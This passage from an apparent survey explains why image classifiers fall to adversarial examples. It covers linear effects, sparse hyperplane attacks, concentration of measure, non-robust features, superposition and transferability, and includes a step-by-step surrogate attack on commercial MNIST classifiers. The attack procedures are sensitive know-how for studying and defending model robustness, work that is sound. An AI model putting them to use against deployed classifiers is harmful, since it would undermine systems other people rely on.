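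In a model with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, shifting every input by 0.05 in the worst direction moves the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel, as in the five-value toy model, and the score typically moves by only 0.01 × 0.05 × √1,000, or about 0.016.

A sparse attack on the same model is harder. Changing one input by a full unit moves the score by 0.01, so the attacker must change 50 inputs to move it by 0.5. But if ten of the weights are 0.1 instead of 0.01, changing five of those ten inputs is enough. The larger weights barely help the dense attack, which now moves the score by 0.545 instead of 0.5. Two models can therefore be about equally vulnerable to dense attacks but very different under sparse ones, because a dense attack depends on the total size of all the weights and a sparse attack depends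 on the largest few.

Engineers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks themselves are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a handwritten digit by increasing amounts along the FGSM direction. They found that the network's class scores changed in straight segments and that it gave the wrong label over a wide range of ε. They then tested a radial basis function network, a very non-linear model that is confident only near typical examples of a class. FGSM still made it mislabel 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

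Later tests counted against the strict version of this account. A network built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, is exactly linear within each of many small regions, but its slopes change at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that FGSM directions cross many of these regions and tend to cross more than random directions do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that linearity does not easily explain why multi-step attacks beat single-step ones.

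Neither point rules out a looser version, in which the slopes change along the way but mostly keep their signs. That would be enough for FGSM to work. This version is less convincing for sparse attacks, because the slope predicted the effect of large pixel changes poorly in the GRS experiments.

### An argument made for few changes

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) addressed sparse changes directly. Hamming distance is another name for the ℓ0 count.

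The explanation starts with a simple model that cuts the input space with m hyperplanes, flat surfaces that each divide the space in two. Each hyperplane has a linear expression that is positive on one side and negative on the other. The m signs together identify a cell, and the model assigns a label to each cell. Twenty hyperplanes can produce 2²⁰ cells, slightly more than a million.

Let M be the table of coefficients, with one row per hyperplane and one column per input value. A column lists how much each of the m expressions changes when that input value rises by 1. Theorem 1 gives a sufficient condition for a sparse attack:

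*An attacker can move from any point in one cell to some point in a target cell by changing at most k input values, if some linear combination of at most k columns of M has the target cell's signs.*

The proof is short. The coefficients of the combination form a change d with at most k non-zero entries, and Md has the target signs. Add c copies of d to the input x. With b for the constants in the expressions, their new values are

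M(x + cd) + b = (Mx + b) + c·Md.

The first part stays fixed while the second grows with c. Once c is large enough, the second part outweighs the first in every expression, so every sign matches the target.

For example, suppose two expressions equal 3 and −2, and the attacker must make the first negative and the second positive to reach the target cell. If raising one input value by 1 changes the expressions by −1 and +4, raising it by 4 makes them −1 and 14, so the attacker reaches the target cell by changing a single value.

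How many values an attacker needs to change depends on how easily columns of M combine to give the right signs. Shamir and colleagues assume that the entries of M are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. With k = 1, a single column must have exactly the right pattern of signs. For m = 20 there are about a million possible patterns, so the model needs about a million inputs for a matching column to be likely.

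With k = 2, far fewer inputs are needed. As the attacker varies the proportions in which two columns combine, the signs flip one at a time, producing exactly 2m patterns, or 40 when m = 20. A model with 250 inputs has 31,125 pairs of columns, which give 1,245,000 patterns counting repeats, more than the 1,048,576 possible patterns of 20 signs.

Because some patterns repeat, the pairs don't cover all of them. If the pairs were independent, they would cover about 70% of the patterns. In an experiment with a random matrix, they covered only about 35%, because pairs that share a column overlap. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% with more than 250 inputs. With a few hundred inputs or more, changing two values is usually enough to reach any of the million cells. For general k, the researchers estimate that n must exceed about 2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k), again assuming independence.

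### From hyperplanes to neural networks

For neural networks, the argument takes a different route, and m now stands for the number of classes. A ReLU network turns n input values into m class scores, and the map is linear within each region. The attack works as follows:

1. Pick any input y that the network places in the target class, even one that looks nothing like x.
2. Draw a straight line from x to y and record how the m scores change along it. This gives a path from the scores of x to the scores of y.
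3. Choose m input values and freeze all the others.
4. Within the current region, solve m linear equations in m unknowns to find how the chosen values must change for the scores to follow the path.
5. On reaching the border of a region, work out the new slopes and continue.

If the procedure reaches the end of the path, the altered x has exactly the same scores as y, and so the same label. The attacker has changed only m values, however many steps this takes. The argument relies on this property of the ℓ0 count. It fails for the ℓ2 norm, because many tiny steps can add up to a large distance.

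The procedure can get stuck if the new slopes beyond a border lead straight back across it. Changing one more value, m + 1 in total, lets the attacker avoid this. The steps could still shrink so that the procedure converges on a point short of the target, and Shamir and colleagues have not proved that this never happens.

They tested the prediction on MNIST, which has m = 10 classes, using a small network with 95.72% accuracy. They took the 11 pixels that vary most across the training pictures and ran the search 1,000 times. Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a "7" into each of the other nine digits by changing those 11 pixels out of 784. The search found no examples with 10 pixels. These results match the predicted m + 1, but they come from one small network.

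The argument's biggest limitation is that it lets input values grow without bound. In the two-expression example, the attacker had to raise a value by 4, which is impossible for a brightness between 0 and 1. The randomness assumption is also doubtful for images, since neighbouring pixels probably have similar effects on the scores.

The limit on values matters. Shamir and colleagues concluded that adversarial training should have no effect on whether such examples exist. Yet sTRADES, the CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse changes, kept 58.0% robust accuracy when GRS changed 20 pixels, or 60 input values, far more than the 11 that the argument predicts for ten classes. GRS may have missed some successful changes, but the result suggests that training can help a great deal when pixels must stay within their valid range.

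### Results that hold for any classifier

Other results make no assumption about how the classifier works. They use a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure, which means that if a region fills half of the space, almost every point outside that region is close to it.

Suppose an input is a string of 10,000 zeros and ones, and its label is whichever digit is more common. About two-thirds of random strings have between 4,950 and 5,050 ones, so an attacker can change the label of most strings by altering about 50 digits, or 0.5% of the input. A cleverer rule for dividing the strings into two equal groups wouldn't make the labels much harder to change.

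Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a general version for inputs with n values between 0 and 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. Let U be the highest probability density of that class, which is 1 if its members are spread evenly over the whole space and larger if they are bunched together. Then with probability at least

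1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n),

a random member of the class is either already misclassified or becomes misclassified after a change to at most k values. The altered values stay in the valid range, unlike those in the hyperplane argument.

The proof starts with all inputs that the classifier does not assign to the class, which fill at least half of the space. By concentration of measure, the inputs more than k changes away from all of these fill at most 2·exp(−k²/n) of the space. Multiplying this bound by U limits how much of the class can be that far away.

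The number of changes needed grows with √n, where n is the number of values in the picture, so a larger picture needs a smaller fraction of its values changed. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If U is 1, changing 111 of them (2√n, or about 3.6%) is enough for at least 96% of the class. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the number is 776, or about 0.5%.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a result for ℓ2 changes in which the required size does not grow with n. Their result is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes, which most experiments test.

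In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial problem in which they knew the exact shape of the data. The classifier had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions came from a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that moved along the inner sphere found errors at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

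They proved that even a tiny error rate makes this unavoidable. If a classifier is correct on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution falls. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the distance only to about 0.23. Because the proof uses ℓ2 distance, it explains changes spread across many values, but not how many values a sparse attack needs to change.

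### Natural images need not fit the assumptions

Both results depend on how the data are spread out, and natural images are not spread like points on a sphere or random noise. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that included 1% of the digits but whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from the digits to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust by this measure.

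Shafahi and colleagues showed that having many inputs does not by itself make a problem hard. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool, but they proved that the best possible classifier would be just as robust as before if the permitted ℓ2 change grows in proportion to the picture's width. The enlarged digits have more pixels but are no more varied, so U rises enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

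Later work tried to estimate the limit that concentration sets on robust accuracy for real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found a large gap between this limit and the best trained models in most settings. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that the limit for CIFAR-10 is above 93.7% when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ constraint). An ordinary network scores about 0% under the same constraint, so concentration explains very little of its weakness. But the estimate does not show that anyone could train a classifier that reaches the limit.

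The limit may also be too high, because it allows the ideal classifier to make its errors on any pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) instead required the errors to fall on pictures with uncertain labels, where real models tend to make theirs. This lowered the limit in every setting the paper considered.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) works out the objection for sparse changes. It proves that if a classifier resists changes to k values on nearly all inputs, then at least one class must have nearly all its members in a region of volume at most C·exp(−k²/n). C is at most 2 if the classifier assigns that class no more than half of the space.

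This condition is not hard to meet. To resist changes to 200 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a class would have to fit into about four millionths of the space. Natural images almost certainly take up far less, since random pixel values almost never form a recognisable picture. Small volume alone does not guarantee robustness, because the regions of different classes could overlap or touch, but Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also far enough apart. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) had already used similar structure in the data to build a classifier with proven guarantees.

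People also recognise pictures after a few pixels have changed, so at least one robust classifier of natural images exists. The concentration results are correct, but they don't show that image classifiers must be fragile.

### What trained networks do with the rest of the space

If the data do not make this weakness unavoidable, it must come partly from where trained networks put their decision boundaries. Natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs, and training uses only images near that surface.

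In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the surface, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training picture on the correct side. A short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary. This step usually spreads over all n input values, changing each by about 1/√n if the step has length 1, so it looks like faint noise. The model explains dense changes well, but it does not predict that changing a few pixels will be enough. It is also incomplete for dense changes, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors without leaving the surface of their sphere.

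Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the input space a network gives to each class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of inputs the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. Most of the results still look like noise to a person.

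They measure the spread of these samples with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. A second method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours.

| CIFAR-10, 3,072 input values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
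|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

The figures 3,060 and 20, which the researchers often compare, come from different methods, but the gap is very large on either measure. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

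Random noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and the samples start as noise, so they keep most of that spread if the gradient moves each one only a short way. The result therefore shows mainly that a "cat" region exists close to almost any noise image. Distances from natural images were similar but slightly smaller, so the result is also relevant to real pictures. The comparison with natural images is less fair, because a person would also recognise a cat in many slightly noisy pictures that aren't natural images.

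To connect dimension with vulnerability, the researchers model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's average radius, calculated as a root mean square. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, each of which adds 1/6 on average. With D = 3,072, this term is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in its own directions.

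In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, which is still a distance of about 7. By comparison, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture. The toy model reproduces the trend, but its changes are larger than those in real adversarial examples.

### Cause or correlation?

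Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy varied widely. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, and those regions were farther from random images. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far higher than that of natural images. In these networks, a person could recognise samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes as a horse, a dog or a deer.

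This is a correlation. None of the networks had been trained specifically to shrink these regions, so adversarial training could have improved robustness and lowered the dimension separately. The correlation is also imperfect, since one network had 43.21% robust accuracy although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A causal test would shrink the regions by a method other than adversarial training and check whether robustness improved.

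An earlier study found the opposite pattern for a different kind of robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a picture of another class and measured how many random directions they had to let it change along before the network became 50% confident in the target class. Fewer than 72 were enough on CIFAR-10, which gives each class region an effective dimension above 3,000. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and image corruption. The two studies measured both dimension and robustness differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but high dimension clearly isn't harmful in every respect.

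In the 2022 experiment, Fort and colleagues found that it made little difference whether each direction involved many input values or few. If this also holds when each direction is a single input value, changing a few dozen values would be enough to reach any class. But their search did not limit how far the values could move, so it has the same weakness as the hyperplane argument. Salvatore and colleagues did not test sparse changes. They compared ℓ2 distances with robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and a point close to the original in ℓ2 distance may differ from it in every value.

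### Which accounts predict that a few values are enough?

The accounts make different predictions for a CIFAR-10 picture.

| Account | Changes it explains | Values needed for a sparse attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects | Dense, and sparse if a few weights are large | Depends on the largest weights | Slopes shift during a large change |
| Hyperplanes and ReLU regions | Sparse | About 11 | Values may leave the valid range |
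| Concentration in the cube | Dense (ℓ2) and sparse | About 111, for 96% of a class | Assumes evenly spread data |
| Concentric spheres | Dense | No prediction | Artificial data |
| Dimpled manifold | Dense | No prediction | Errors also occur on the data surface |
| Large class regions | Dense | No prediction | Evidence is a correlation |

In the GRS experiments, changing ten pixels, or 30 values, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 0.1%. Thirty values is well below the 111 in the concentration result, even though that result assumes data much easier to attack than natural images. Ordinary networks are therefore more fragile than the geometry of the space requires. Thirty is closer to the hyperplane argument's 11, but the tasks differ. The GRS attack had to keep every pixel in range and needed only to produce some wrong label, while the hyperplane argument reaches any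 chosen label with no limit on the values.

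## Do models rely on patterns that small changes destroy?

Ordinary image classifiers are more fragile than geometry alone requires, so part of the cause must be what they learn. A classifier trained for accuracy uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including faint ones that people never notice. If a small change to the picture can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can exploit it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea and tested it in two experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

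### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal in a picture looks. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

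E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change δ to every input:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

Suppose an input has two values. Value A is either +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the label 90% of the time. Value B is always +0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. After rescaling, B has a usefulness of 1 and A only 0.8, so a model trained for accuracy should prefer B. But if an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, A's usefulness falls only to 0.7, while B's falls to −1, because the attacker can turn every +0.05 into −0.05.

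Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker can make. An attacker who can change only one value, but by any amount, can reverse A as easily as B.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model of image data, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature and adversarial training suppresses it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images.

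### Training on robust features alone

One of the two experiments tries to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Take a training picture, say of a cat, and another picture chosen without regard to the cat's label, say of a truck.
3. Adjust the truck picture by gradient descent until the robust network's last layer before the class scores responds to it almost as it does to the cat.
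4. Label the result "cat", and do the same for every training picture.
5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered pictures.

The truck's own features are unrelated to the label "cat", so in principle only the features that the robust network uses can predict the new labels. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

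They found that the new network resisted attacks much better than an ordinary one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table shows the accuracies they reported, in per cent, with and without a targeted PGD attack.

| Training method and pictures | No attack | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
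| Ordinary training, control pictures | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary training, robust-feature pictures | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

Changing the training pictures raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 42% at a perturbation size of 3/255, although the new network never trained on adversarial examples made against it. The weakness therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. At 8/255 the new network loses this protection, while the adversarially trained network still has 61.6% robust accuracy.

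Crawford and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features came back. When they used the new network in step 1 to build another set of pictures, those pictures looked much more like the control pictures than the robust ones. They suggest that a robust feature can contain smaller non-robust patterns, which a network then learns during ordinary training. If so, filtering the pictures this way is not enough to remove non-robust features.

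### Training on wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough by themselves. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target label for it, and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network gave that label. They stored the altered picture under the target label. To a person, the training set looks wrongly labelled, with cats called "dog" and ships called "horse". The researchers then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

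In one version, they chose the target labels at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave every picture in a class the same wrong label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
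| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learns from the visible content will give wrong answers. If every training picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a network that has learned what cats look like will label a test picture of a cat "dog". The network can answer "cat" only by using patterns it learned from the faint changes that pushed other pictures towards "cat", so those patterns must also occur in real cat pictures.

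In their own run, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. The 33.4% is lower than the original 43.7%, but still far above what visible content could explain.

It is less clear what kind of patterns these are. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares them to lens flare, which the camera produces but which can still help someone predict things about a scene. They may also be useful only in some circumstances. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features help only when a network learns from labelled examples. It also identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those pictures.

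### Examples that are defects of one network

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain useful features, but not that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples that do not. The attack looks for a picture x′ near the original x that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x′, y).

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong label t. The second keeps ten other networks fᵢ, which have the same design but different random starting weights, on the correct label y. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The rates for ordinary PGD were 99.6% and 52.1%.

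Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that assigned each class a wrong label. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of normal test pictures correctly, while one trained on the new examples classified 2.5% correctly. The second network had learned the visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of the test pictures the wrong label set by the rule.

A toy problem shows how such defects can arise. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can still classify the pictures correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then changed the model's answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through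 the data gave a robust classifier, so the weakness came from memorising wrong labels.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that equals it on every real picture but changes sign just beside each one. This function is useful and non-robust, so by this definition every data set has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their definition, but point out that such artificial features would not let a network learn from the relabelled pictures. The experiment with those pictures is therefore better evidence than the definition alone. Ilyas and colleagues also reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing defects would not remove the ones that do.

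### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for the examples that do not use features of the data. To tell them apart from the examples that do, they train four more networks with the same design and average their outputs. They measure how much this average changes between the original and the altered picture, then divide by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the alteration affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it affects only the attacked network.

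The table gives the percentage of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. All the networks are ResNet-50s. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Limit ε | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Ordinary training on robust-feature pictures | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 | 27.8 | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | 40.3 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 42.8 |
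| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5 |

On an ordinary network, most successful adversarial examples are bugs when the changes are extremely faint, but almost none are at the usual limit of 8/255. Nakkiran's attack, which searches for bugs, still found them nearly every time at that limit. PGD rarely finds them there because it follows the gradient, which tends to lead towards features. The table therefore shows only what PGD finds. For the adversarially trained network, the share of bugs at 8/255 is high partly because few attacks succeed.

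The score also rests on the assumption that anything that affects several networks of the same design is a feature of the data, although the networks could share a defect. Some evidence supports this assumption. Patterns learned from the data should survive random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, since the network saw such changes throughout its training. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of examples built to fool only one network went back to the correct label.

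Sharpness-aware training gives better evidence that the two kinds differ. It looks for parameters where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware training more than halved the share of bugs at 1/255, but the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the network's features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average change to 1.61. A method can therefore remove many bugs without making the features more robust.

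### Three features in two dimensions

Neither account covers how a network stores its features internally. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly changes the values read for others. This effect is called interference.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers but has to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

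w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer stores the features by multiplying each direction by the strength of its feature and adding the results. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored numbers by that feature's direction and adding the products. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.3, the layer stores (0.3, 0). The readings are 0.3, −0.15 and −0.15. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three features come back correctly. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

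Now suppose the model answers "yes" when its reading of feature 1 is at least 0.2, and an attacker can change the strength of each feature by up to 0.06. If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker could lower the reading only to 0.24, and the answer would stay "yes". In superposition, the attacker can also raise features 2 and 3 by 0.06 each. Each increase lowers the reading by another 0.03, so it falls to 0.18 and the answer becomes "no".

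### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active, because a network stores more features when each is active less often. They then attacked each network with changes one-tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks designed around the known features. Standard gradient attacks showed the same trend, apart from a dip where features had paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the networks they compared, interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

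The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody knows all of their features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few learned directions at a time. On ImageNet, these rebuilt the activity of more robust ResNet-18s more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, though a single FGSM step raised it only to 128.

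In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that other differences between the networks could explain the better reconstruction. They also cite a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that used a different measure and found that the number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, predicted the attacks themselves. In their toy task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the class with the most evidence is correct. They can therefore recalculate the correct label after any change and exclude attacks that really do change the class. The network squeezes the classes through a narrow layer. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change for moving an input from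 class j to class k is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. PGD found nearly this change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. That is not surprising, since the network is linear and PGD follows its gradient. A more informative test gave the layer as many dimensions as classes. The directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

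Stevinson and colleagues then added narrow layers to vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, they compared how strongly an attack pushed towards each class, excluding the original and target classes, with the strength predicted from interference. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and only 0.16 with ten. But Shi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat across widths. Interference in the last layer therefore shapes some attacks on these networks, but reducing it there does not make them robust. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

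### Are these accounts rivals?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi used the same kind of toy network with 100 features, but multiplied 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The weak features stood in for non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

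The result fits both accounts, but the experiment's design almost guarantees it. The attack could change an input by a tenth of the average input size, which is roughly five or more times the strength of an active weak feature. Storing features that an attacker can overwhelm so easily brings little benefit. The toy network also only reconstructs its inputs, so there are no labels for a feature to predict, and Elimadi chose the non-robust features by strength alone. Nobody has shown the same chain of causes in a real classifier.

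The accounts differ on whether a network with a separate dimension for every feature would be robust. If non-robust features in the data are the cause, the network should still be fragile, because those features would still help it predict the labels. If superposition is the main cause, it should become robust. The toy task of Stevinson and colleagues cannot settle this. Its correct label follows every change to the evidence, so the data contain no faint pattern that an attacker could reverse without changing the correct answer.

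Small changes can also fool a network without non-robust features or superposition. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white pictures, the data had only one obvious feature, but the network became fragile because it fitted wrong labels. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence about real pictures, and it supports non-robust features as one major cause. Superposition may explain why some features are easier to disturb than others, but the causal evidence for this still comes from toy models.

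### Would changing a few values be enough?

None of these accounts predicts how many input values an attacker must change. The definition of a non-robust feature allows any kind of limit, including an ℓ0 limit on the number of values changed, but the experiments used dense changes, and Nakkiran's bugs were dense too. In the CIFAR-10 relabelling experiment, the ℓ2 limit was 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value on the 0-to-255 scale if the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values.

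Some parts of a dense change matter more than others. When *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks, recognisable shapes appeared, such as a frog. These shapes did more damage than the rest of the perturbation despite their smaller area and norm, though they were still much larger than a handful of pixels.

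Superposition also fits dense attacks best, because many small disturbances add up. A few large changes could work if some features interfere strongly, much as a few large weights make a linear model vulnerable to sparse attacks. The number of features disturbed doesn't give the number of pixels changed, though, because a single pixel's effect spreads through the network and can disturb many features.

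Researchers could repeat the relabelling experiment with sparse changes by altering 20 pixels in each training picture, storing it under the wrong label, and training a new network on the results. If that network did well on ordinary pictures, sparse attacks would also be using real features of the data, but if it did badly, they would probably be exploiting defects in the attacked network.

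## Why does an example made for one model often fool another?

In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary PGD examples made for one network also fooled a newly trained one about half the time. This tendency, called transferability, lets an attacker who cannot see inside a model build an example on a surrogate and submit it to the target. This can work on the first attempt, unlike an attack that estimates gradients from hundreds of queries.

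### How an attacker uses a surrogate

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two ways to get a surrogate model. The attacker can train one on their own data for the same task, though success then depends partly on luck. Or they can send inputs to the target and train the surrogate to reproduce its outputs, which works better the more closely the surrogate's decision boundary matches the target's.

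Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used imitation against two models that they had trained on MNIST digits through Amazon's and Google's commercial services. The attack needs only the label that the target gives each picture:

1. Collect 100 digits and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled digits.
3. Make a new version of each picture by shifting every pixel a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the target's label.
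4. Ask the target to label the new pictures, add them to the training set and retrain. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds bring the total to 800 queries.
5. Run FGSM on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. The changes to Amazon's digits were fairly large, with ε at 0.3, almost a third of the brightness range. The surrogate was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, and Amazon's model turned out to be one too. But examples made with a neural network surrogate, using the same number of queries, still fooled Amazon's model 87.44% of the time.

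### A change that is just large enough for one model

The first transfer experiments used much smaller changes. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 pictures and trained networks on each. They found the smallest changes that fooled one network, then tested them on the others. They also enlarged each change from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, keeping its direction. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that the second network misread.

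| Second network | Smallest change | Enlarged change |
|---|---|---|
| Same training half, different layer sizes | 26.2 | 98 |
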